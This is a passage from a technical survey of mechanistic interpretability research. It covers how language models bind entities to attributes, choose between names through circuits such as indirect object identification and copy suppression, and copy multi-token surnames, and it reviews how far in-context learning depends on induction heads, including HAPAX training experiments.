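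To separate the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues paired texts and moved the vector at the last token from one text to the other, as in the lookback experiment. They designed the pairs so that each mechanism would lead to a different entry. In the 2-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2, the positional mechanism determined nearly all the answers when it pointed to the first or last of 20 entries. When it pointed to a middle entry, it determined only about 20% of them, and many of the other answers came from nearby entries. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) reports the same weakness for this model.

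Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise the mixture in a formula for the logit of the candidate answer in entry $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

The three mechanisms point to entries $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. The positional term is a bell curve around $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ is greatest near the middle of the list. The other two terms each add to the logit of a single entry, with strengths learned from the data. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 against the model's real output. Exact position alone scored 0.44, which is worse than assigning every entry the same probability (0.50). These scores come from runs designed so that the mechanisms pointed to different entries. In ordinary text all three point to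 the same entry, so an imprecise positional term does less harm.

The number of bindings also matters. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, a preprint from a small company, gave models lists that assigned a task to each name, followed by irrelevant text and a question about one name. They recorded the list length at which accuracy fell below halfway between chance and its level with a single binding. Across 29 open models with up to 12 billion weights, this length ranged from 3 to 24, the longest list they could test. Size alone doesn't explain the range, since the Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 from 410 million weights to 12 billion. The models are small by current standards, and a second method of measurement gave conflicting results for the GPT-2 models, so the figures are weak evidence about today's largest systems. They do show a difference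 from a program, where reading one variable doesn't get harder because there are 20 others.

### Variables that stand for roles

In all of these cases the model binds one particular word to another. A more abstract variable would stand for a role that any word can fill. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such variables in Llama3-70B. They gave it patterns of random tokens, such as "moss tin moss", "oak fin oak" and then "rain cup". This pattern is ABA, so the next token is "rain", whereas in the other pattern they used, ABB, it would be "cup". The ordinary induction rule doesn't help here, because neither word appears in the earlier examples. The model got 95% of these problems right.

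Yang and colleagues identified three groups of attention heads that solve the problem in sequence. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads at the second "moss" attend to the first one and pass on its place in the pattern instead of its identity. This marks the token as an A. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the completed examples to predict that another A comes next. In later layers, retrieval heads find "rain", the token that fills role A in the unfinished example.

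The main evidence again comes from transplanting activations. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts in which the same token completed an ABA pattern in one and an ABB pattern in the other. Moving a head's output from one prompt to the other changes the token's role but not the token itself. For the heads they identified this way, the transplant shifted the prediction towards the answer for the other pattern. When they removed these heads one after another, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed control heads from the same layers instead, it fell to zero only after they had removed almost all the heads in the model.

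Symbolic induction heads are mostly different from the induction heads that copy a surname such as Veldrakis. Across all heads, the correlation between symbolic induction scores and prefix-matching scores was only 0.13. A model's ability to repeat a surname is therefore weak evidence that it can reason with abstract roles.

High accuracy doesn't prove that a model uses variables either. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models on the same two patterns and varied how often each token appeared in both roles. They changed only the vector that encodes the role and measured how often the answer flipped to the other pattern's answer. When every token could fill either role, the answer flipped 98% of the time. When each token appeared only as an A or only as a B, it almost never flipped, although accuracy on familiar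 kinds of examples stayed near 100%. Those models had learned which tokens go with which role, much like the table of token pairs. On a task with two entities and two attributes, the same restriction reduced the flip rate for binding IDs from 100% to 44%.

Li and Webb also got a flip rate of 100% from a network with no attention, so attention may not be essential for this kind of variable. However, their networks read only a few tokens, and their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two groups of heads. The results suggest why invented names might work well as variables. Ordinary text combines the pieces of names in many different ways, which should favour learning a general procedure over memorising a list of associations.

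### How much of a token gets through

The description of the induction circuit assumes that a head can copy any token accurately, but the circuit's vectors have limited capacity. In the smallest GPT-2, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each head passes its values through only 64, which must be enough to distinguish about 50,000 tokens. At position 9, the residual stream must also hold both "dra" and the record that "Vel" came before it.

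Compressing the record of Vel does little damage, because the head only has to tell Vel apart from the other tokens in this text. Compressing dra is riskier, because the output has to single it out from the whole vocabulary. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the 50,000 tokens correspond to random directions in the head's 64 dimensions. They can't all be at right angles, so a vector that promotes dra also promotes every token whose direction is similar, and the closest one typically receives about half of dra's boost. In the earlier example, a boost of 12 logits raised dra to a probability of 76%. With this interference, the probability would be about 52%. If two heads together gave the same total boost, it would be about 65%.

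A small two-layer model without feed-forward layers shows this kind of leakage, even though real tokens don't have random directions. For almost all tokens, one earlier occurrence of a pair made the second token more likely, though the size of the boost varied widely. Tokens with vectors similar to the correct token's also became more likely, with a boost roughly halfway between that of the correct token and that of a random one. Compression alone doesn't explain why the boost fell sharply from the correct token to its nearest neighbour but only a little further from there to the fifteenth-nearest.

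I take this as an objection to perfect copying more than to copying as such.

The correct token only needs a higher score than the others, and the rest of the model can help by lowering the scores of continuations that make no sense.

### Looking backwards and changing a value

A program that stores a pair of items can usually look up either one from the other, but transformers are better at finding the second from the first. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Born a Transformer*, using strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits. They asked Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, which character came just after or just before a given one. Every model did better on the character after, at every length and with every prompt.

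The architecture doesn't require this difference between forward and backward copying. An induction head uses the previous-token head's record of Vel as an address. Another kind of head, which Veitsman and colleagues call an anti-induction head, can use the same record as content: at a later dra, it attends to the earlier dra and copies out Vel. Removing the induction heads ruined forward copying and barely affected backward copying, while removing the anti-induction heads did the reverse. Fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) largely closed the gap between the two in a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights. The advantage in forward copying therefore seems to come from training on ordinary text.

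Changing a variable's value is harder. After the instructions "x = 3" and "x = 5", a program that reads x gets 5. The equivalent for a transformer is to return what followed the most recent occurrence of a repeated token. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on this task with texts of up to 100 tokens, then tested it on texts of 101 to 200. Accuracy fell on the longer texts, but stayed perfect when the token occurred only once or when the model had to use its first occurrence. When larger models did plain copying of nonsense Latin paragraphs of about 500 tokens, their errors almost always began after a repeated token that had more than one continuation in the text.

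### Graded vectors and discrete symbols

Binding IDs form a continuous space, unlike the values of a program's variables, which are discrete. Feng and Steinhardt mixed binding IDs in different proportions and found that many of the mixtures worked as new IDs. But when two IDs were close together, accuracy fell towards 50%, which is what guessing between two people would give. Yang and colleagues also found that abstract roles weren't fully abstract, since the outputs of their symbol abstraction heads still contained some information about the particular tokens.

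A system built from graded quantities can still use symbols. A computer's voltages are graded, but its circuits push each one back to a clear 0 or 1 before small errors can add up. In a transformer, softmax does a weaker version of this by turning a moderate lead in score into most of the attention. This works well when one match is clearly the best, but poorly when two addresses are alike.

Of the three properties, content fits the comparison with a variable best, because when researchers replace it, the model's answer changes accordingly. The model also has addresses, which the lookback experiment separates from content, but they can blur or coincide in ways that a program's addresses can't. Copying is only approximately independent of content, since the same heads copy almost any token but copy some better than others. This is usually enough to copy a surname like Veldrakis, provided the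 model first picks out the right person.

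## How does a model pick the right name and spell it out?

To repeat the surname Veldrakis, a model must first predict that a name comes next and whose name it is, and so raise the probability of the first token, Vel. It must then complete the surname with dra and kis. An induction circuit can complete a name, but it is much less useful for choosing one, because the token before a name seldom identifies the person.

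The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". But the earlier "to" was followed by "the", so the basic induction rule would promote "the". Researchers call the task of predicting "Mary" indirect object identification, and it has become the standard example of how a model chooses between names. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the smallest version of GPT-2 performs this task.

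The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences made from 15 templates. The average gap between the two names' logits was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

### Ruling out John

A model can complete every sentence of this kind with a simple procedure. It lists the names so far, crosses out any name that has occurred twice, and outputs the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes, carry out this procedure. The procedure does not require the model to represent Mary as the person receiving the drink, so the task is simpler than binding people to facts about them.

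They found the heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along one path, such as the direct path to the logits. If the gap between Mary's and John's logits shrank a lot, that path mattered. They then looked for the heads that influenced the ones they had just found.

The computation starts at the second John, where two kinds of head respond to the repetition. Duplicate-token heads attend to the first John. Induction heads attend to "went", the token after the first John, using information that previous-token heads have stored there. Both kinds of head mark John as repeated and pass on the position of the first John. In this circuit, that is the induction heads' useful contribution, rather than their usual role of promoting the token they attend to, which here would be "went".

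S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) bring this information to the end of the sentence. At the final "to", they attend mostly to the second John, and their output changes the queries of the name mover heads so that those heads attend less to John. The S-inhibition heads' output contains both the name and the position to avoid, and the position has the larger effect. To check where the position information comes from, Wang and colleagues altered it in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads. The resulting drop in the logit gap was at least 88% as large as the drop from altering the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

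Three name mover heads, in the tenth and eleventh of the model's 12 layers, produce the answer. They attend from the final "to" to the earlier names. With John suppressed, Mary gets 59% of their attention on average. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended to one name alone. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A name mover therefore writes much the same thing as an induction head, but it finds its target by eliminating a candidate rather than by matching the previous token.

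Two more heads do the opposite. These negative name mover heads also attend to Mary, but they lower her logit.

Wang and colleagues found the last class of heads by accident. When they removed all three name movers at once, the logit gap fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They picked out the eight strongest and called them backup name mover heads. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, one attends more to the first John, and one seems to copy the subject of the clause.

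### Why some heads lower the right answer

The negative heads are useful on ordinary text, though they can look like a defect. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of the two, L10H7, on a large sample of web pages. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict "love" again. L10H7 builds its query from that prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

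The head's weights fit this description. For 85% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token's logit is among the ten that the head lowers most when it attends to that token. For 96% of tokens, a query that encodes a prediction of the token matches that same token best. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, which accounted for 76.9% of its effect on the model's output.

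In the Mary sentence, L10H7 responds to the name movers' prediction by making the correct answer less likely. Across ordinary text, however, it reduces the loss, because names and other words that have already appeared are often the wrong continuation. In "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the next word should be "passwords", not another "Adobe". An article that mentions Veldrakis a dozen times contains many more places where her name doesn't come next, so a model needs a way to limit copying as well as a way to copy.

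Copy suppression also explains part of the recovery after the name movers are removed. If nothing predicts Mary, the negative heads stop lowering Mary's logit. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the recovery to the two negative heads. The backup heads also contribute, because they attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, so they attend more to Mary when the name movers are removed.

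### How complete is the explanation?

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by keeping only its heads, each at the positions where it contributes to the circuit. They replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit gap was then 87% of the full model's, a figure researchers call faithfulness. A circuit can score high on faithfulness and still be incomplete. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, though those heads clearly affect the answer.

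A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checks that the two still agree. They still agreed when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets for which the two logit gaps differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the whole effect. Heads outside the 26 must therefore be able to produce much of the effect. The analysis also didn't explain the feed-forward layers, although the model needs those after the first to do the task.

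The 87% also depends on the method of measurement. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes. When they cut the connections between heads that the circuit leaves out, instead of replacing whole heads, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favoured Mary more strongly than the full model did. When they took the replacement outputs from single sentences instead of averages, scores fell. Even with a fixed method, scores varied so much between sentences that the circuit matched the model on average but not in many individual cases.

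Miller and colleagues also point out that the replacement method determines which task the circuit has to perform. An average over similar sentences keeps whatever they have in common, including that a name comes next. The experiment therefore explains how GPT-2 chooses Mary over John once it is predicting a name, but not why it predicts a name rather than "the" or "him", a step that is a large part of predicting Vel.

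Another weakness appears when both names recur, because eliminating repeated names then leaves no candidate. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives something away. The model then wrongly preferred John 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%. This confirms that the model relies on repetition to tell the two names apart, though not entirely, since it still preferred Mary in more than three quarters of cases.

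*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) followed this up and found that the isolated circuit did better on such passages than the full model. This is an artefact of the test, because isolating the circuit cuts every input to the duplicate-token heads except the one from the second John, so these heads can't detect that Mary has occurred twice. The full model uses the same heads, but they also receive inputs from the repeated Mary. An article about Marta and her colleagues, in which everybody's name recurs, is closer to this harder case than to the original sentence.

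### Does the same circuit appear in larger models?

The best evidence that models of different sizes use the same kinds of attention heads to pick a name is *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024). It examined Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, at many points during training, and found name mover, S-inhibition and copy suppression heads in all of them. The name movers and copy suppression heads together accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the answer.

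The smallest of these models, however, had no duplicate-token heads and seemed to rely on induction heads to detect the repetition. Copy suppression helped in Pythia instead of hurting, because both names were already strong predictions by that stage and the heads lowered the one that had occurred more often, John. Individual heads also changed function during training. One head in the smallest model became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the model kept solving the task, so the procedure seems more stable than the heads that carry it out. Tigges and colleagues used only 70 sentences, though, and a single family of models, all small by current standards.

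*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), a single-author preprint, extends the test to Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion weights. Removing one attention head eliminated at least 80% of the logit gap in each of three Qwen models, whereas Pythia models required the removal of two to five heads. Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, but the two families also differ in their training data and tokenizers.

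This is weak evidence for the same circuit. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head is in the first layer, so it can't be a name mover, which depends on S-inhibition heads in earlier layers. Removing first-layer attention in those models also wiped out their recall of facts such as the capital of France, so it probably damages something that many tasks need. Venkatesh measured how concentrated the effect is and didn't look for name movers.

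### Choosing between many earlier mentions

Templated sentences contain few places to copy from. In a novel, the current token may have dozens of earlier occurrences with different continuations, and a copying head has to give one of them the most weight. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, examined how heads do this in Mistral-7B, an open model with 1,024 heads, as it processed four novels.

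Oskin selected 16 "reader heads", which attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, and tested them with a rule that predicts whatever followed the occurrence they attend to. Adding this rule to a predictor based on word statistics raised agreement with Mistral's top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points. Always copying what followed the latest occurrence added 0.6 to 0.7 points, and the best rule that used only the text added less than 1 point.

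One of those text-only rules, the longest-suffix rule, picks the earlier occurrence preceded by the longest run of tokens that also precedes the current position. An induction head that could match on any number of tokens would do the same. The novels were split into halves, and the heads were chosen on one half and tested on the other. The longest-suffix rule picked the same occurrence as the reader heads only 44% of the time on one half and 51% on the other.

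In about a tenth of the cases where the heads supplied a prediction, they were right and the longest-suffix rule was wrong. In nearly 80% of those cases, the occurrence they chose shared no preceding token with the current position. To continue "to pay the", the heads went back to a phrase beginning "to tell the" in the same scene, where the next word was about a coach. After "said the", they copied "sergeant" from "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier. The heads seem to favour the right scene or person, as choosing a name requires.

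The same heads also respond to literal matches. Thirteen of the 16 were chosen on both halves of the novels, and all thirteen attended more strongly after longer matches. They apparently combine suffix matching with some other information about the content. The size of that other contribution is uncertain, because the cases where the rule fails necessarily have little matching text, and Oskin didn't measure how common such occurrences are among all the candidates. The study also didn't remove any heads, so it shows that they correlate with the model's predictions, but not that the model depends on them.

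### Copying pieces and copying whole words

Wang and colleagues used only single-token names, so choosing a name also completed it. Veldrakis is more than one token, so the model still has to write most of the surname after choosing it.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* finds two ways of copying words and names in four open models with about 7 to 8 billion weights. Token induction heads, the familiar kind, copy one token at a time. Concept induction heads copy a lexical unit, which is a word or name that the model handles as a single item even though it takes several tokens, such as "waxwing" (w, ax and wing).

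To find the concept heads, the researchers put a word made of several tokens, such as one beginning with w and ax, after a sequence of random tokens and then repeated the sequence. They took each head's output at the position just before the word was due again and transplanted it into a text where the word had not appeared. A head that copies one token at a time should help the model predict w. A head that carries the whole word should also help it predict ax one step later. The researchers therefore scored concept heads by how much they raised the probability of the word's second token. They scored token heads using random tokens, by their effect on the next token.

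The two scores identified largely different heads, which also attend to different tokens. If the model is about to copy "windowpane", which splits into window, p and ane, token heads attend to window and concept heads attend to ane. Attending to ane makes sense for concept heads because it is the first position where the model has the entire word.

The researchers then removed each kind of head and tested the models on lists of ten items. In Llama-2-7B, the result was a clear division of labour:

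| Task | Without token induction heads | Without concept induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translate words, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |

The model can still copy English words after either kind of damage because it can copy them in both ways. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

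When the researchers removed a model's strongest token heads and asked it to copy a whole sentence, it paraphrased. With 32 of these heads removed, Llama-2-7B changed "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines" and left out the words "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8B, asked to copy a short program, rewrote the program's loop in a more compact form.

The concept heads seem to carry a word's meaning but little of its spelling. The researchers took the output of the 80 strongest concept heads from a prompt that translated a Spanish word into Italian, and put it into a prompt that translated a Japanese word into Chinese. Llama-2-7B then tended to give the Chinese translation of the Spanish word.

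### What this implies for a name the model has never stored

A model can paraphrase a sentence and still give a good answer, but it has to reproduce a surname exactly. It may well have a lexical unit for Churchill, because those tokens appeared together many times in its training data, but it has none for a rare name like Veldrakis. The model should therefore rely mainly on the token route to copy rare surnames exactly, and damage to that route should harm the copying of rare names more than famous ones.

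This is an inference from the results above, because the whole units in those experiments were subjects from a dataset of facts, such as Paul Chambers, not invented people. The closest evidence is that the model fails to copy random tokens once the token heads are removed. Some heads also raised the probability of a random token two steps ahead, but the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest for known names, so concept heads don't seem to pick up arbitrary strings of tokens nearly as well as familiar ones.

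An invented surname isn't quite a random string, though. By the time the model has processed kis, it has information about the whole name and the person, and may have built a temporary unit for her. Oskin found that keys in Mistral-7B carry traces of several preceding tokens, so some record of Vel and dra probably reaches the position of kis. Concept heads that attend there could then help select Marta, and perhaps supply part of the spelling.

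Removing the token heads and asking the model to copy invented surnames would help settle this. If the temporary unit holds only meaning, the model should still refer to the right person but fail to reproduce her name, for example by writing "the engineer" or a more common surname beginning with Vel. If the unit also holds the order of the pieces, the model should still spell Veldrakis correctly.

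## How much do large language models depend on induction heads?

A language model without its induction heads might lose only the ability to repeat exact strings such as Veldrakis, or it might lose much of its ability to use the context. Researchers have made two claims about this that are easy to confuse. The copying claim is that induction heads do most of a model's verbatim copying. The general claim is that induction heads, or heads that work in a similar way, are responsible for most in-context learning.

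In-context learning can mean doing a task from examples in the text. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should predict "Cairo", which appears nowhere in the context. The term can also mean that a model's predictions improve as a text goes on. A recurring surname improves later predictions without demonstrating any task, so evidence about one meaning doesn't automatically apply to the other.

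### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues proposed the general claim in 2022, as a hypothesis about large models. They mostly used the second meaning of in-context learning, and measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th:

$$S = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Here $L_t$ is the average loss at position $t$ over many texts. In models with more than one layer, $S$ was below 0.15 nats early in training (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50.

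Induction heads formed in the same window, which Olsson and colleagues call the phase change. Training loss normally falls more and more slowly, but it briefly fell faster during the phase change and at no other point in training. The one-layer model, which can't form induction heads, showed no such speed-up.

The final value of $S$ hardly depended on model size. Olsson and colleagues found about 0.4 nats both in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion weights. The large models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of that advantage within the first ten tokens. $S$ may mostly reflect verbatim copying, which a two-layer model can already do. If it measured learning from examples, we would expect it to grow with model size, because large models are much better than tiny ones at tasks like naming capitals.

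### What the six lines of evidence cover

Olsson and colleagues gave six arguments for the general claim, drawing on 34 models and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads.

| Argument | Kind of evidence | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form when $S$ rises | Correlation | Up to 13 billion weights |
| Mixing neighbouring keys makes $S$ rise in one-layer models, and earlier in two-layer ones | Change to the architecture | One and two layers |
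| Removing induction heads lowers $S$ | Ablation | One to six layers |
| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Examples | 13 billion weights |
| The known mechanism should improve later predictions, and could extend to abstract patterns | Analysis of weights | Mainly two layers |
| Small and large models give similar measurements | Analogy | Up to 13 billion weights |

Only ablation directly tests whether a trained model depends on these heads. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all of $S$ came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues treated their ablations of small models with feed-forward layers as only suggestive, since removing a head also disrupts whatever the feed-forward layers do with its output. They ran no ablations on the large models, because of the cost. They rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context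 learning in large models as correlational and of medium strength.

They also noted that the correlation could mislead, because the phase change may be the point at which a model learns to combine heads in different layers. Other circuits that need two layers would then appear at the same time as induction heads and could account for some of the improvement. Larger models have more heads and so more room for such circuits. The timing is also less precise for the large models, which had only 14 or 15 saved snapshots each, compared with 200 for the small ones.

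In the ablations, removing most of the other heads raised $S$. Olsson and colleagues explain that a damaged model predicts fewer tokens from its general knowledge of language, which leaves more for copying to improve. $S$ can therefore rise while the model gets worse, because it measures how much the context adds to the model's other predictions.

### Heads that represent the task

To answer "Cairo", a model has to work out from the examples that it should name a capital, then recall Egypt's capital from its weights. Function-vector heads seem to handle the first step. Their output represents the task the examples demonstrate, and so triggers the right operation on the new item.

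*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the effects of removing function-vector heads and removing induction heads. According to the summary in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025), removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy on in-context tasks more. In fully trained models, $S$ depended strongly on induction heads but didn't correlate well with task accuracy. The 2022 ablation results for $S$ could therefore be correct and still reveal little about how models learn a task from examples.

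Yin and Steinhardt also found that some heads had the high prefix-matching scores of induction heads early in training and later became function-vector heads. Models might therefore need to form induction heads first, even if the finished model relies on other heads for most tasks. Their evidence was correlational. Training a model in which induction heads can't develop normally, and seeing whether it still learns the tasks, would test this directly.

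### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues ran such a test in their paper, a revised version of *In-Context Learning Without Copying*. Their training method is called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a term for a word that occurs only once in a text. They trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with 1 billion weights, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. In the HAPAX model, a token doesn't count towards the loss if the same token has already followed the same preceding token in that context:

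$$\mathcal L_{\text{HAPAX}} = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t \in U} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

$U$ is the set of positions where the pair $(x_{t-1}, x_t)$ is new to the context. At the second mention of Veldrakis, "dra" and "kis" are not in $U$, because each follows the same token as before. "Vel" is in $U$ unless the token before it is also the same as at the first mention. The model still reads every token, so it has as much to copy from as the ordinary model, but training doesn't reward it for predicting repeated pairs.

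This did a great deal of damage to copying. When the researchers repeated sequences of random tokens, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's at the end of training. It developed fewer strong induction heads, and was much worse at tasks where the answer is in the text:

| | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with a prefix-matching score above 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
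| Give the person's name from a sentence | 72.0% | 19.9% |
| Give the organisation's name from a sentence | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Give the place name from a sentence | 58.5% | 34.7% |
| Give the first of five words | 95.6% | 17.1% |

HAPAX ignores nearly a third of the tokens, so part of the damage might have come from having less to learn from. To check, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 training steps, this model repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The damage therefore came from which tokens HAPAX ignored.

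The average loss on held-out text at that point was 2.67 nats for the ordinary model, 2.70 for the random control and 3.76 for the HAPAX model. The gap of 1.09 nats between the ordinary and HAPAX models is about 1.6 bits per token. If the whole gap came from the 31.7% of tokens that complete a repeated pair, it would average about 5 bits for each of those tokens.

That probably overstates the value of copying, because HAPAX training discourages copying as well as no longer rewarding it. Suppose Vel was followed by dra earlier in the text and now appears again. The position is left out of the loss if dra comes next, but counts if cro does. Predicting dra is therefore a mistake wherever the position counts, so training teaches the model to avoid the earlier continuation. Consistent with this, the HAPAX model got worse at repeating natural text as training went on, which Şahin and colleagues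 attribute to a growing incentive not to repeat. Of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the correct token's probability, compared with two in the ordinary model. Its poor score on personal names may therefore reflect both a weaker ability to copy and a learned tendency not to copy.

Learned avoidance could also explain why some prefix matching survived, since a head must find the earlier continuation before suppressing it. Şahin and colleagues suggest another explanation, that previous-token heads are useful for other things, such as assembling words from their pieces, and later heads may respond to their output. When the researchers inserted the output of a layer with previous-token heads into an untrained model, its highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. That is far below the score of a working induction head, but two of the three highest-scoring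 heads in the finished HAPAX model had also responded to this test.

Before settling on HAPAX, the researchers tried to stop induction heads from forming while still rewarding copying. In one attempt, they penalised the attention pattern of an induction head, but the model learned to copy by attending one position further on, where information about the right token was also available. In another, they reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3. A model with 160 million weights then formed about three times as many induction heads as usual. Models seem to learn some way to copy as long as copying reduces the loss. The first attempt also shows that a model with a low prefix-matching score may still be able to copy.

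### Tasks whose answers aren't in the text

If the general claim is right, a model with so little copying should also be bad at learning tasks from examples. Şahin and colleagues tested this on 34 tasks like the capitals one, with five examples before each question. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance, and a model can succeed by copying it. They therefore also tested each task with examples that never contained the right answer.

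| Tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX model | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and counting rules (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms, synonyms, antonyms (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Word translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying or answering questions about a passage (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
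| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

In the standard test, the two models did about equally well overall. With the answer excluded, the difference between them was statistically significant on 28 tasks, and the HAPAX model was more accurate on 26 of those.

The figure of 26 out of 28 makes the HAPAX model look better than it is. On a task of classifying text as positive or negative, excluding the answer from the context cut the ordinary model's accuracy from 64.6% to 2.7%, presumably because it copied wrong labels from the examples. The HAPAX model's accuracy rose from 17.4% to 36.8%. A model trained to avoid repetition has an advantage when every label in the context is wrong, whether or not it is better at classifying text.

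Word forms and translation give a fairer comparison, because the right answer hardly ever appears among the examples and excluding it made almost no difference. The HAPAX model did at least as well as the ordinary model on these tasks. It formed the past tense correctly 78.2% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the ordinary model, but both models' translation scores are too low to conclude much from. Excluding the answer also barely changed the results for naming capitals, a factual task, which the HAPAX model got right 42.3% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the ordinary model.

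A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored pairs of similar tokens, such as the same word with and without a leading space. This removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss, including many that were useful for other things, and average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9% in the standard test. The resulting model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 89% lower than the ordinary model's, but its accuracy at naming capitals was 29.1%, almost as high as the ordinary model's.

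The timing also suggests that induction heads aren't a necessary stage. In two further pairs of 1-billion-weight models, $S$ peaked in the ordinary models at step 1,600 (roughly 3.4 billion tokens), within the window that Olsson and colleagues reported. In the HAPAX models, $S$ stayed near zero and then became negative. Yet accuracy on the tasks with the answer excluded stayed below 3% in both kinds of model until step 3,000 (roughly 6.3 billion tokens), then rose in both. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated $S$ using only tokens that an induction head couldn't have predicted, the sudden jump disappeared. The rise in $S$ during the phase change therefore seems to be mostly a rise in copying.

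The results were similar for models with 2.8 billion weights. The HAPAX model averaged 25.2% on the 34 tasks, compared with 23.0% for the ordinary model, but its accuracy on personal names was 12.1%, compared with 58.3% for the ordinary model.

These results show that a model trained differently can learn the tasks from examples with much weaker induction circuits. They don't prove that an ordinary model does without its own. In fact, removing just two previous-token heads from the ordinary model brought its accuracy close to zero, while the HAPAX model's accuracy declined more gradually as the researchers removed more of these heads. Previous-token heads also supply circuits other than induction heads, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of induction heads. But it suggests the ordinary model had come to rely on a few heads for something other heads could have learned to do.

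### Tracing induction heads to their training data

A study from January 2026, *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, changes the training data too, but starts from the heads and works backwards. It uses a method called influence functions to estimate how much each training text contributed to a particular head. In simplified form, the influence of a text $z$ is

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla L(z)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

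Here $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the text $z$, which determines how training on $z$ would change the head's weights, and $\nabla f$ is the gradient of a measure of the head's performance. Both gradients are taken with respect to that head's weights only. Their product is large when training on $z$ would change the weights in a way that affects the head's performance. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss, and its inverse accounts for how a weight change of the same size affects the loss more in some directions than in others.

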